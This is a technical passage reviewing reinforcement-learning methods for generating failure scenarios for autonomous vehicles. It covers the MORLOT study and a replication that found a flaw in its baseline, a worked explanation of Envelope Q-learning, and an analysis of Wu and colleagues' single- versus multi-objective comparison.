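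Ul Haq and colleagues did not compare MORLOT with a general multi-objective learner because such methods are for competing objectives, while MORLOT is for independent ones. However, the requirements do compete for the next action. In the same state, one requirement's table may rate braking the car in front highest while another's rates moving the pedestrian highest, and the agent can do only one.

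The MORLOT evaluation also left out repeated single-objective learning because of the budget argument. None of the methods it compared with MORLOT was therefore a learning agent, so it cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of the selection rule.

### The original evaluation

The vehicle under test was Transfuser, in CARLA, on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each drive began in sunny weather with another car 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian on a footpath 20 metres away. The vehicle had six requirements:

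- stay in its lane;
- avoid hitting other vehicles;
- avoid hitting pedestrians;
- avoid hitting static objects such as traffic signs;
- reach its destination in time;
- obey traffic lights.

The evaluation compared MORLOT with MOSA, FITEST and random search with an archive. Each method had ten four-hour runs on each road, and the whole evaluation took more than 600 computing hours. MOSA and FITEST used MORLOT's reward functions to score their candidates, but they had to set the complete sequence of up to 2,500 changes before each drive. Both began with groups of six candidates. At about 48 drives per run, a group of that size allows only eight generations, very few for an evolutionary search.

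Ul Haq and colleagues measured effectiveness as the share of the six requirements that a run broke at least once. Their counts give these averages:

| Road | Random search | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.6 of 6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Left turn | 1.7 of 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Right turn | 0.9 of 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

All nine comparisons between MORLOT and another method were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.003 or less. The effect size, Â, is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and Ul Haq and colleagues treat anything above 0.71 as large. MORLOT scored between 0.91 and 0.99 against random search, and between 0.88 and 1.00 against MOSA and FITEST.

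Efficiency was measured by the average share of requirements broken, recorded every 20 minutes. MORLOT had the highest share at every measurement on all three roads, and its lead grew for part of the run. MOSA and FITEST did not beat random search on any road, and MOSA did significantly worse on the right turn.

Random search made the vehicle miss its destination more often than MORLOT did on the straight road (eight of ten runs against five) and the left turn (six against one). Most of MORLOT's lead came from two other requirements. It caused a collision with the car in front in all ten runs on both the straight road and the left turn, and in two on the right turn. It also caused red-light violations in one run on the straight road and seven on the right turn. The other three methods caused neither kind of violation in any of their 90 runs.

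MORLOT led random search by 1.5 requirements on the straight road, and these two requirements account for 1.1 of that lead. They account for 1.0 of 1.2 on the left turn and 0.9 of 1.5 on the right turn. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the car in front well enough to cause such failures. In one MORLOT scenario, the car in front stopped abruptly and slowly left the camera's view, and the vehicle under test hit it.

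A complete absence of collisions in 90 runs can also mean that the program failed to record them.

### The replication

Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code, the same version of Transfuser and the same three roads. They doubled the number of runs to 20 per method and road, which took 720 hours. They did not rerun MOSA or FITEST.

In the code, they found a setting called "RL" that the original instructions did not mention. The simulator's sensors write violations to a file. With the setting on, the program reads and deletes this file at every step, which is how MORLOT detects collisions. Random search reads the file only at the end of a drive, after the earlier entries are gone, so it has to rely on the distance between objects.

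That distance can stay above zero in a collision because the program calculates it from the geometric centres of the objects' collision boxes, while the sensor registers an impact as soon as the boxes overlap. The setting was on by default, so Giamattei and colleagues tested random search both ways. The table shows the average number of violations per four-hour run:

| Road | MORLOT | Random search with sensors | Random search with distances only |
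|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Random search with only distances reproduced the original result, again causing no collisions with the car in front. MORLOT and random search with sensors both caused violations of between two and four of the six requirements, and their coverage did not differ significantly on any road (p ≥ 0.86). Twenty runs were enough to show that both were better than random search with only distances, so the experiment could have detected an advantage for MORLOT as large as the original one.

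Efficiency showed the same pattern, with no significant differences between MORLOT and random search with sensors. Giamattei and colleagues measured the area under the curve of coverage over time, which is larger when a method breaks requirements earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, MORLOT scored 0.52 on the straight road, 0.64 on the left turn and 0.60 on the right turn, while random search with sensors scored 0.57, 0.67 and 0.56.

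Giamattei and colleagues mention one response from MORLOT's developers, who later added the setting to the instructions published with their code.

### Which claims survive

The claims that MORLOT is more effective and more efficient than random search do not hold for this vehicle and these roads. The claim that only MORLOT can cause collisions with the car in front does not hold either, because random search caused them on all three roads once the program counted them properly. On the right turn, random search also caused almost as many red-light violations as MORLOT, averaging 1.20 per run compared with 1.25. On the other two roads, MORLOT averaged 0.05, or one violation in 20 runs, and random search caused none.

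The claim that MORLOT beats MOSA and FITEST is now uncertain. According to Giamattei and colleagues, the code reads the sensor file only at the end of a drive for every method that does not use reinforcement learning. This probably affected MOSA and FITEST too, since neither recorded a collision with the car in front in 60 runs. MORLOT may still be better than both, because MOSA and FITEST did no better than random search when all three had the same disadvantage. But random search may then also be better than MOSA and FITEST.

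Testing several requirements in one campaign and archiving a drive for each is still a sound approach. Random search with an archive does much of this without learning, so a tester should run it first, with the same violation detector, as a baseline for the learning agent.

### Why the Q-tables learned so little

A Q-table is useful only if the agent revisits states. Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding the positions and speeds to make this more likely. However, Giamattei and colleagues found that the published code joined the unrounded values of all 19 state variables into one text string and used it as the state's label, so the slightest difference in speed created a new state. In three extra runs per road, the number of states in the table grew almost as fast as the number of changes, so the agent rarely saw the same state twice.

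The rounding in the paper might not have been enough either. Rain and fog each have 41 levels and light has 61, which gives 102,541 combinations. With 100 possible positions for each of the two cars, the total exceeds a billion, even without counting speed or the pedestrian. A run of 48 drives, with up to 2,500 changes each, has at most 120,000 steps. Drives start from the same conditions, so the agent sees only a small part of this space, but random changes soon lead it to different states.

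In a new state, the table has no learned values for comparing the 17 actions, so the choice is arbitrary. This would explain why MORLOT performed like random search.

The selection rule has a separate problem, because the requirement with the highest reward may not be the easiest to break. Giamattei and colleagues measured these average rewards in MORLOT's runs:

| Requirement | Average reward |
|---|---|
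| Avoid the car in front | 12.1 |
| Avoid pedestrians | 9.0 |
| Avoid static objects | 6.8 |
| Stay in lane | 1.7 |
| Reach the destination | 0.8 |

Static objects rank third because the vehicle is often fairly close to a sign or traffic light, but neither study recorded a collision with one. Giamattei and colleagues observed that MORLOT first found violations of the easy requirements and then spent the rest of its budget on static objects. Ul Haq and colleagues had designed MORLOT partly to avoid wasting time on requirements that the vehicle never breaks.

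By contrast, the rule never selects the traffic-light table, except perhaps at the start of a drive. Before a violation, the traffic-light reward is zero, which always ranks below the positive reward for static objects, a requirement that never leaves the list. MORLOT's red-light violations in the original evaluation must therefore have come from random changes or from changes it made for other requirements.

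Another reason the reward for missing the destination gives poor feedback is that it starts at its maximum, with the whole route ahead, and falls as the vehicle advances, almost regardless of what the agent does. The agent therefore cannot learn from it which of its changes delayed the vehicle.

The selection rule probably did little harm in these experiments, since the choice of table hardly matters if every table gives an arbitrary action in a new state. The rule would do more harm with learners that worked, because the agent would become good at steering the vehicle towards signs it never hits.

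### One requirement and a neural network

Giamattei and colleagues then removed the selection rule and tested one requirement at a time. They first compared Q-learning, deep Q-learning and random search on collisions with the car in front. Q-learning still did no better than random search, and it chose all 17 actions about equally often. The table's weakness alone was therefore enough to prevent learning.

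Deep Q-learning, which needs no table, caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn. On the straight road, it found its first collision about an hour earlier on average. On the left turn it did worse than random search. Tests on two more requirements brought the total computing time, including the replication, to 1,680 hours. The table compares deep Q-learning with random search by the number of violations found:

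| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the car in front | more (p = 0.004) | fewer (p = 0.002) | more (p = 0.003) |
| Stay in lane | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Avoid pedestrians | fewer (p = 0.005) | more, but not significantly (p = 0.051) | fewer (p = 0.02) |

Deep Q-learning was significantly better in two of the nine cases and significantly worse in three, so the abstract's claim that the new agent outperforms random search is too broad. Giamattei and colleagues more cautiously suggest in their discussion that learning helps when random search rarely finds a violation. The results fit this suggestion. On the right turn, for example, deep Q-learning was the only method in the replication or the extension that made the vehicle leave its lane, and it did so in two of 20 runs. But they proposed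 this after seeing the results, and the differences in lane departures are too small to confirm it.

A distance reward can mislead an agent that does learn, as happened on the left turn. The agent steered the lead car back towards the vehicle under test, which reduced the gap and increased the reward at each step but rarely led to a collision. When the changes were random instead, they mostly cancelled out, so the lead car drove straight on, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped partly in the lane. Transfuser then failed to avoid the stopped car. This was the most common kind of crash on all three roads, so a high collision count may come from finding the same weakness many times.

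Giamattei and colleagues recommend changing the reward, the state and the actions:

- A reward that estimates the probability of a collision would take speed into account as well as distance.
- Positions relative to the vehicle under test would let the agent recognise the same traffic situation at different places on the road.
- Actions such as "change lane", each lasting for many simulation steps, would show their effect sooner than a throttle change of 0.1.

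Wu and colleagues' tester already uses driving behaviours of this kind.

Neither study combined deep Q-learning with MORLOT's selection rule, so they do not show whether the method would work with better learners. A tester who tries this should also change the rule. One option is to set a requirement aside after a fixed number of drives without improvement in its smallest distance, and return to it only if time remains. Another is to take turns among the unbroken requirements, so that the agent also uses the traffic-light learner. That learner would still need a graded signal, such as the vehicle's speed as it approaches a red light.

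## Provoking several violations in one scenario with Envelope Q-learning

To find joint violations, a tester agent has to consider both requirements every time it changes the traffic. MORLOT's agent considers only one at a time, because it chooses each change from a single requirement's Q-table. Wu and colleagues instead use Envelope Q-learning, in which one neural network predicts how each change will affect every requirement in the chosen set.

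Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) introduced the algorithm in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*. They designed it for problems with unknown weights and trained a single network for all weight vectors instead of a separate policy for each.

The original experiments with Envelope Q-learning covered the treasure-hunting submarine, a fruit-tree navigation task, a dialogue assistant and the video game Super Mario Bros. Yan and Tabassum (2025), in *Generalized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Envelope Updates in URLLC-enabled Vehicular Networks*, apply the same kind of update to vehicles, but their agent drives the vehicle, controlling its speed and acceleration and selecting its wireless network. Wu and colleagues instead use the algorithm to test an autonomous vehicle.

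### One network for every weight vector

The network takes the state and a weight vector as input. With Wu and colleagues' 40-number state and two requirements, the input has 42 numbers. For each of the 12 actions, the network returns a vector with one Q-value per requirement, so the output has 24 numbers.

The agent takes the action whose Q-values have the highest weighted sum. The table shows three of the 12 actions with invented Q-values for the distance and route requirements:

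| Action | Q-value for distance | Q-value for route | Sum with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Sum with weights (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Vehicle behind changes lanes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

With equal weights, the agent makes the vehicle ahead slow down. With a weight of 0.8 on distance, it makes that vehicle brake hard. The table keeps the Q-values fixed for simplicity. In a trained network they vary with the weights, because a Q-value includes the rewards from the rest of the drive, and those rewards depend on later choices that the agent makes using the weights.

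### The training loop

A training drive runs as follows:

1. The program draws a random weight vector, such as (0.3, 0.7).
2. The agent observes the state and feeds it to the network together with the weights.
3. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum or, with probability ε, a random one.
4. The simulator runs for one time step, and the monitor calculates one reward for each requirement.
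5. The program stores the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state in the replay memory.
6. The program takes a random batch of stored steps, pairs them with newly drawn weight vectors, and updates the network.
7. The agent returns to step 2 until the drive ends.

The updates in step 6 start only once the replay memory is full. The program uses *prioritised replay*, which replays a step more often when the network's prediction for it was far off. A second copy of the network supplies the values for the next state, as in ordinary deep Q-learning.

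The stored record in step 5 leaves out the weights. Once the vehicle ahead has braked, the car responds the same way whatever the agent was trying to achieve. The program can therefore use a step from a drive with weights (0.3, 0.7) to learn what to do when the weights are (0.9, 0.1). Pairing one simulated step with ten weight vectors gives ten training examples. The extra examples contain no new information about the car, however, so a requirement stays unexplored if no drive comes close to breaking it.

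### One update in numbers

Suppose a stored step has the reward (0.2, 0.1), the program pairs it with the weights (0.5, 0.5), and the discount factor is 0.9. For the next state, the network outputs two candidate vectors of future value, (0.8, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.6).

- The weighted sum of the first candidate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.
- The weighted sum of the second is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, so the program selects the second.
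- The target for the first requirement is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65.
- The target for the second is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

The program then adjusts the network so that its prediction for the stored state and action, given equal weights, moves towards (0.65, 0.64). The weights determine which candidate is chosen, but the target is still a vector. If the step had ended the drive, the target would be the reward alone, because there would be no future value to add.

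In general form, the target **y** for a weight vector **w** is

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

Envelope Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions a′ and other weight vectors **w**′. An earlier method by Abels and colleagues also used one network for all weights, but it took the maximum only over actions.

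The difference appears when the two candidates come from different weight vectors. Suppose the network's best option is (0.8, 0.1) for input weights of (0.5, 0.5), and (0.5, 0.6) for weights of (0.2, 0.8). The agent found the balanced outcome under weights that favored the second requirement, and the network does not yet return it for equal weights. With equal weights, the earlier method would use only (0.8, 0.1), which gives a target of (0.92, 0.19) with a weighted sum of 0.555. The envelope update also considers (0.5, 0.6), and its target has a weighted sum of 0.645. An outcome found under one weight vector therefore immediately improves the policy for another.

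Envelope Q-learning is named after the outer boundary, or convex envelope, of the candidate vectors. For each weight vector, the update selects the point on this boundary with the highest weighted sum. Here it selects (0.8, 0.1) when the first requirement has a weight above 0.625, and (0.5, 0.6) when the weight is lower.

A program cannot search every possible weight vector, so it searches a sample. With four sampled vectors and 12 actions, each update compares 48 candidates.

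Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge on values with the best achievable weighted sum for every weight vector. Each round reduces the largest error in the weighted sums to at most γ times its previous size, so with γ at 0.9, at most about 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds. The proof assumes that every round updates the values for all states, actions and weights. A neural network that learns from a limited number of drives only approximates this.

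### Why training shifts from one loss to another

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's prediction is, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Yang and colleagues use two. The first compares the vectors entry by entry, and the second compares only their weighted sums:

$$L_A = \lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{Q} \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_B = \left|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}\right|$$

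If the network predicts (0.60, 0.30) in the example above, the errors are 0.05 and 0.34. The first loss is 0.05² + 0.34² ≈ 0.118. The weighted sums are 0.645 for the target and 0.45 for the prediction, so the second loss is 0.195.

The second loss cannot detect errors that cancel out. A prediction of (1.00, 0.29) also has a weighted sum of 0.645, so its second loss is zero, although it greatly overstates the first entry and understates the second. The first loss for this prediction is 0.245.

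The first loss has a different weakness. A small change in the weights can change which candidate wins, and the target vector then jumps:

| Weights | Winning candidate | Target vector | Weighted sum of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.62, 0.38) | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.65, 0.64) | 0.646 |
| (0.63, 0.37) | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.92, 0.19) | 0.650 |

The weighted sum hardly changes, but the second entry of the target falls from 0.64 to 0.19. Such jumps are hard for a network to reproduce, and a realistic problem has many of them. Yang and colleagues explain that the large number of separate solutions makes the first loss very uneven and hard to minimise directly.

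They therefore combine the two losses and change the mixture during training:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_A + \lambda\,L_B$$

The value of λ starts at 0 and rises slowly to 1. Early on, the first loss brings the predictions close to rewards that the agent can obtain. Later, the second loss pulls them towards better weighted sums. This gradual change from one problem to another is called *homotopy optimisation*, and it helps because the network starts each stage from the result of the previous one.

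When λ reaches 1, the loss no longer penalises errors that cancel out in the weighted sum, so the separate entries of the predicted vector may drift. Such an error can also spread to updates for other weights. Suppose the network predicts (1.00, 0.29) under equal weights when the true value is (0.65, 0.64). When the program updates an earlier step for the weights (0.9, 0.1), it ranks this false vector, with a weighted sum of 0.929, above a correct candidate of (0.92, 0.19), with a weighted sum of 0.847. A tester can detect such errors by comparing the predicted vectors with the discounted rewards from actual drives.

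Wu and colleagues' reward of 10 for a collision causes another problem, because the first loss squares each error. If the network predicts 0.5 and the target is 10, the squared error is 90.25. An ordinary error of 0.3 contributes 0.09, about a thousandth as much. Unless the program limits the size of its corrections, a few collisions can dominate a batch, and prioritised replay will select those steps more often.

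### The single-objective version

Wu and colleagues compare this agent with one that uses deep Q-learning on a single reward, the average of the two signals. The state and the 12 actions are the same. The table shows both agents at each stage, with the numbers from the worked update:

| Stage | Envelope Q-learning | Deep Q-learning on one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Drawn at random | Always (0.5, 0.5) |
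| Network input | State and weights, 42 numbers | State, 40 numbers |
| Network output | Two Q-values per action, 24 numbers | One Q-value per action, 12 numbers |
| Choice of action | Highest weighted sum, or random | Highest Q-value, or random |
| Reward | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.15 |
| Stored step | State, action, reward vector, next state | State, action, reward, next state |
| Future value | Best vector over actions and weights, (0.5, 0.6) | Highest value over actions, 0.55 |
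| Target | (0.65, 0.64) | 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.645 |

The single target of 0.645 equals the weighted sum of the vector target, so when the weights are equal, both agents are looking for the same policy and would score the same with perfect training. Any advantage for the multi-objective agent has to come from drives under other weights. For example, a drive with a weight of 0.9 on distance may reveal a way to cause a near miss, which the envelope update can then use for equal weights. This benefit has to outweigh the disadvantage of having to learn many weightings from the same number of drives.

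The two programs also differ in ways unrelated to the reward. Wu and colleagues built the multi-objective agent from Yang and colleagues' original code and MORL-Baselines, a library of multi-objective algorithms introduced in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023). The single-objective agent uses DeepCollision's implementation. Wu and colleagues mention prioritised replay only for the multi-objective agent. If the single-objective agent samples its memory uniformly, part of any difference in results may come from the replay method.

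Running the Envelope Q-learning program a second time with the weights fixed at (0.5, 0.5) would give a cleaner comparison, because the code and replay method would be identical and only the variety of weights would differ.

### Training settings

Each agent trains for 1,200 drives of up to five steps, or at most 6,000 steps in total. Pareto Q-learning needed about ten times as many on the much simpler treasure problem. Reusing steps under many weights makes up for some of this, but 6,000 steps is still little experience for a network with 42 inputs.

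The agent needs retraining for each pair of requirements because the rewards change. With ten pairs and two algorithms, this takes at least 20 training runs, or 24,000 drives.

After training, Wu and colleagues freeze the network and run each agent for 100 evaluation drives. They describe freezing the training-related parameters and leaving the rest, which may include ε, unchanged. If ε is unchanged, the agents still take some random actions during evaluation. This affects how to interpret the results, because an agent that always chose its best action from the same starting position would repeat nearly the same drive, apart from randomness in the simulator.

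Wu and colleagues chose the network's architecture and the learning settings using pilot studies and Optuna, a program that tries combinations of settings and keeps those that score best. The user chooses how settings are scored. If the score is the average reward, Optuna may select settings that raise one signal a great deal and leave the other low. A tester who wants joint violations should score settings by how many they produce, and should allow both agents the same number of trials.

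### Whether the weights adapt

In the abstract of their first version, Wu and colleagues write that Envelope Q-learning "dynamically adapts multi-objective weights". They also say that the reward vector guides the agent in updating the weights. A reader could take this to mean that the program increases the weight of whichever requirement is lagging behind.

The program draws the weights at random, and no reward influences the draw. Training changes the network's internal parameters, and λ rises gradually, but the weights are only an input. The agent adapts its behaviour when someone supplies different weights.

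Yang and colleagues describe a form of adaptation that takes place after training. A person can give the agent new weights, or the agent can infer hidden ones on a new task from a few trials with a scalar reward. Inferring weights would help a tester who can score sample failures but cannot say how much each requirement counts.

Wu and colleagues are also inconsistent about when the program draws the weights. In their pseudocode it draws them once per drive, but in their description of the method the agent draws new ones at every step. An agent that keeps the same weights for the whole drive has the same priorities for all five steps and can carry out a plan. If the weights change at every step, the agent may make the vehicle ahead brake hard when distance has a weight of 0.9, then make it crawl when the route has that weight.

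The number of weight draws per drive also affects how unevenly the two requirements are weighted. If the weight on the first requirement is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, then with one draw per drive, one requirement counts at least three times as much as the other in half of the drives. With five separate draws per drive, the average weights are that uneven in only about 5% of drives.

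Learning can work in both cases, because the stored steps do not include the weights and the target is calculated from the best later choices, whatever the agent did next. But the network learns from different experience in each case. A tester who reimplements the method should follow the pseudocode, because a Q-value for one weight vector estimates the returns when the agent uses that vector for the rest of the drive.

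### Which weights the evaluation used

Wu and colleagues do not state which weights the multi-objective agent received in its 100 evaluation drives. The answer has to come from their code. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the research group's account, Simula-COMPLEX, lists a public repository called MOEQT, after the name of the method in the first version. The 2026 revision cites a separate repository called MORL. Anyone who repeats the experiment should establish the evaluation weights from the code for the revision before interpreting the results, because the possible choices test different things:

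- If the weights were always (0.5, 0.5), both agents pursued the same goal, and the comparison shows which one learned it better.
- If the program drew new weights for each drive, the multi-objective agent pursued many different goals. Its scenarios would then vary more than its competitor's even if it had learned no better, and drives with one-sided weights would probably produce fewer joint violations.
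- If the weights were fixed at some other value, the agent had a different goal from its competitor throughout.

A tester can avoid the ambiguity by dividing the evaluation drives among a few stated weight vectors. For example, 20 drives at each of (0.1, 0.9), (0.3, 0.7), (0.5, 0.5), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) would show at which weights the joint violations occur. The single-objective method would need five times as much training for the same comparison, because it requires a separate agent for each vector.

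### Limits of the method

Because the agent compares actions by weighted sums, it can miss a balanced policy such as Combined in the earlier example.

A large collision reward also reduces the effective range of the weights. If distance has a weight of 0.1 and jerk 0.9, a collision adds 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to the weighted reward, while jerk adds at most 0.9 in one step. A crash can therefore still earn more reward when the weights appear to prioritise jerk.

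The network needs a fixed list of actions because it returns a separate vector for each and the agent compares them all. Choosing an exact braking force from a continuous range would require a different algorithm. The current list lets the agent instruct only one of the two vehicles at each step. To instruct both at once, it would need 6 × 6 = 36 actions, and a third vehicle would raise that to 216.

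Wu and colleagues tested only pairs of requirements to keep the number of experiments manageable, but the algorithm accepts more. With all five requirements, the network would have 45 inputs and 60 outputs, which is not a large increase. Covering the weights would be harder because random draws would rarely come close to any particular combination of five priorities. Scenarios that violate all five requirements may also be so rare that the agent never encounters one during training.

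### Signs that training has failed

The total reward can rise while the agent learns nothing useful about one requirement. A tester should therefore plot the reward for each requirement separately, for example averaged over every 50 drives. If one rises and the other stays flat, the agent is probably optimizing only the first.

In the first version of the study, for example, 99 of the single-objective agent's 100 evaluation drives on one road broke the route requirement, and none ended in a collision. Choosing actions at random caused five collisions on the same road.

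To find the cause of a flat signal, the tester can run the trained multi-objective agent with all the weight on that requirement:

- If the signal rises, the agent can influence it, and the problem lies in a conflict with the other requirement or a difference in scale.
- If the signal stays flat, either the network has not learned how to raise it or the car almost never breaks the requirement. Interfuser's time to collision is an example of the latter.

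Random testing helps distinguish between these last two explanations. If random changes break the requirement more often than the trained agent does, the car can fail and the training is at fault. The single-objective agent in the first version caused no collisions on any of the six roads, while random choices caused between one and six per 100 drives on five of them. The agent may have caused none because the smaller collision reward in that version did not make up for ending the drive early. Wu and colleagues dropped the random baseline in the revision, which removes this check. Running 100 random drives would add little to the 1,200 drives used for training.

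The tester can also give the network the same state with weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). If the network outputs the same action for all three, that action may be best for both requirements. If this happens in nearly every state, the network has probably learned to ignore the weights, and the agent behaves like a single-objective one.

Q-values higher than any possible return are another warning sign. With a discount factor of 0.9, a drive without a collision can return at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1, for each requirement, so a Q-value of 7 for jerk would mean the network is overestimating. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it always takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem with *double Q-learning*, in which one copy of the network selects the best candidate and the other estimates its value.

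## What the direct comparison of single- and multi-objective learning found

Wu and colleagues found no earlier systematic comparison of single- and multi-objective learning on interdependent requirements, so the evidence comes mainly from their study, which has two versions with different conclusions. In the first, from February 2025, they reported that multi-objective learning was clearly better. The revision was retitled *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, and its code repository is dated 2026. In it, they report that the two approaches are about equally effective, but that multi-objective learning produces more varied scenarios.

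### The first version

In 2025, Wu and colleagues called their multi-objective tester MOEQT. They used two requirements: the car must not collide with any object, and it must complete its route within a time limit. They compared MOEQT with a single-objective agent, which learned from the average of the two rewards, and with random choice of actions. Both learning agents trained for 1,200 drives. Each method then ran 100 drives on each of six roads, with these numbers of joint violations:

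| Road | MOEQT | Random choice | Single-objective agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of 600 drives | 68 | 17 | 0 |

MOEQT's lead over random choice was statistically significant on Roads 1, 2 and 4. On Road 3, random choice found more joint violations, but the difference could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues replayed the drives and concluded that the more complex layouts of Roads 3, 5 and 6 made the car drive more cautiously and so crash less.

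The single-objective agent did worse than random choice, even after training. The totals for each requirement show where it failed:

| Total of 600 drives | MOEQT | Random choice | Single-objective agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 77 | 19 | 0 |
| Route failures | 296 | 141 | 201 |

The single-objective agent had learned something about delaying the car, but 153 of its 201 route failures came from Roads 3 and 4. On each of the other four roads, it caused fewer failures than random choice did. MOEQT's 68-to-0 win over such a weak competitor is little evidence about multi-objective learning. The comparison with random choice is more informative, and MOEQT found four times as many joint violations as random choice did.

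Wu and colleagues blame the fixed equal weights, arguing that the single-objective agent could not change the importance of each requirement during a drive and so maximised one reward at the expense of the other. The results on Road 4, with 99 route failures and no collisions, fit this description. However, MOEQT does not adjust its weights to the situation either, because the program draws them at random. If the weights made the difference, it is more likely because MOEQT trained on some drives in which collisions counted for much more than delay.

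### Problems with the counts in the first version

Under the written definition, the car breaks the route requirement if it runs out of time or has a collision. Every collision should therefore count as a joint violation, but the published counts do not match. On Road 1, MOEQT caused 25 collisions and 17 joint violations, while random choice caused three collisions and one joint violation. On Road 4, MOEQT caused 34 collisions and 33 joint violations.

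If the definition were applied strictly, MOEQT would have 77 joint violations and random choice 19, still a ratio of about four to one. The larger problem is that the second requirement hardly affects the results. Of the 96 collisions that the two methods caused, 85 counted as joint violations, so the number of joint violations mostly reflects the number of collisions.

Some of the crashes may also be duplicates. Wu and colleagues averaged the time to collision over the steps of each drive, and the mean for MOEQT's 15 crashes on Road 2 was 0.000 seconds, which is possible only if the value was zero or very close to it at every step. All 15 drives therefore probably ended in the first step, after a single action, and the agent may have repeated one that had caused a crash. This is an inference from the average that could be checked against the recorded drives.

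On Road 6, MOEQT and random choice each produced one joint violation. Both drives ended after 87.567% of the route, so the two methods probably found a crash at the same spot. The times to collision differed, so the traffic was not identical.

### Overall results of the revision

The revision tests five requirements in ten pairs on six roads. With 100 evaluation drives for each combination, each method has 6,000 drives. Wu and colleagues put all results on a scale from 0 to 1, on which a higher value means a more effective tester:

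| Measure | Multi-objective | Single-objective | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average closeness to a violation | 0.501 | 0.516 | Â = 0.476 |
| Violations of a single requirement | 0.595 | 0.561 | odds ratio 1.151 |
| Severity of those violations | 0.543 | 0.586 | Â = 0.434 |
| Joint violations | 0.323 | 0.272 | odds ratio 1.274 |
| Severity of joint violations | 0.543 | 0.568 | Â = 0.455 |
| Collisions | 0.452 | 0.438 | odds ratio 1.063 |

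All the differences are small, but all except the one in collisions are statistically significant. With so many drives, even a slight difference passes a significance test.

The odds of an event are the number of drives with it divided by the number without it. If 32.3% of the multi-objective agent's drives contain a joint violation, its odds are 32.3 ÷ 67.7, or 0.477. The single-objective agent's odds are 27.2 ÷ 72.8, or 0.374. The odds ratio is then 1.28, close to the published 1.274, which suggests that the averages for violations and collisions are shares of drives. The multi-objective agent therefore produced about five more joint violations per 100 drives.

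In this comparison, an Â of 0.5 means no difference, and a lower value favours the single-objective agent. For the severity of joint violations, Â was 0.455, only slightly below 0.5.

Wu and colleagues conclude that multi-objective learning finds more violations, while single-objective learning finds more severe ones. The second finding may follow from the first. Severity is averaged over the violations each agent found, so an agent that finds the same severe violations plus some mild ones will have a lower average. Suppose both agents found the same 27.2 joint violations per 100 drives, with an average severity of 0.568, and the multi-objective agent found another 5.1 with an average severity of 0.41. Its overall average would be 0.543. The single-objective agent would then appear to find more severe violations, even though it found none that the multi-objective agent missed.

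This calculation does not prove that the extra violations were mild. To check, a tester could compare the most severe violations from each agent, for example the worst ten in every 100 drives.

### More varied scenarios

The clearest difference in the revision is in the variety of the traffic. Wu and colleagues measured this in four ways:

| Measure of variety | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Number of different sequences of behaviour by the other vehicles | odds ratio 1.388 |
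| Difference between those sequences, compared action by action | Â = 0.649 |
| A weighted version of that difference | Â = 0.895 |
| Difference between the vehicles' recorded movements | Â = 0.812 |

The last measure uses dynamic time warping, a method that can compare two recordings even if the same movement happens faster or later in one of them. It can distinguish two drives in which the vehicles received the same commands but moved differently.

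An Â of 0.895 means that if a tester picked one set of drives from each agent at random, the multi-objective agent's set would be more varied about nine times out of ten. The multi-objective agent was ahead on all four measures on every road and for nine of the ten pairs of requirements. For the tenth pair, route completion and jerk, it was behind on only one measure, by 0.024.

The two agents used a similar number of different sequences, but Wu and colleagues explain that the single-objective agent's sequences were more alike. Two drives can count as different just because one vehicle slowed down in step 4 of one drive and braked hard in step 4 of the other.

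However, most of these measures cover all the drives, including those in which the car broke no requirement, so an agent could score highly by producing many different harmless drives. Random choice would do very well on the first measure, because there are 248,832 possible sequences of five actions and 100 full-length random drives have about a 98% chance of containing no exact repeat. Variety is useful to a tester mainly when it occurs among the failures, and the revision does not report it for failures alone.

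The variety might also come from changing the weights. Wu and colleagues do not specify whether the program drew new weights for each evaluation drive. If it did, the multi-objective agent's drives would differ more even if the agent had learned no better. A tester could get some of the same variety from several single-objective agents with different weights.

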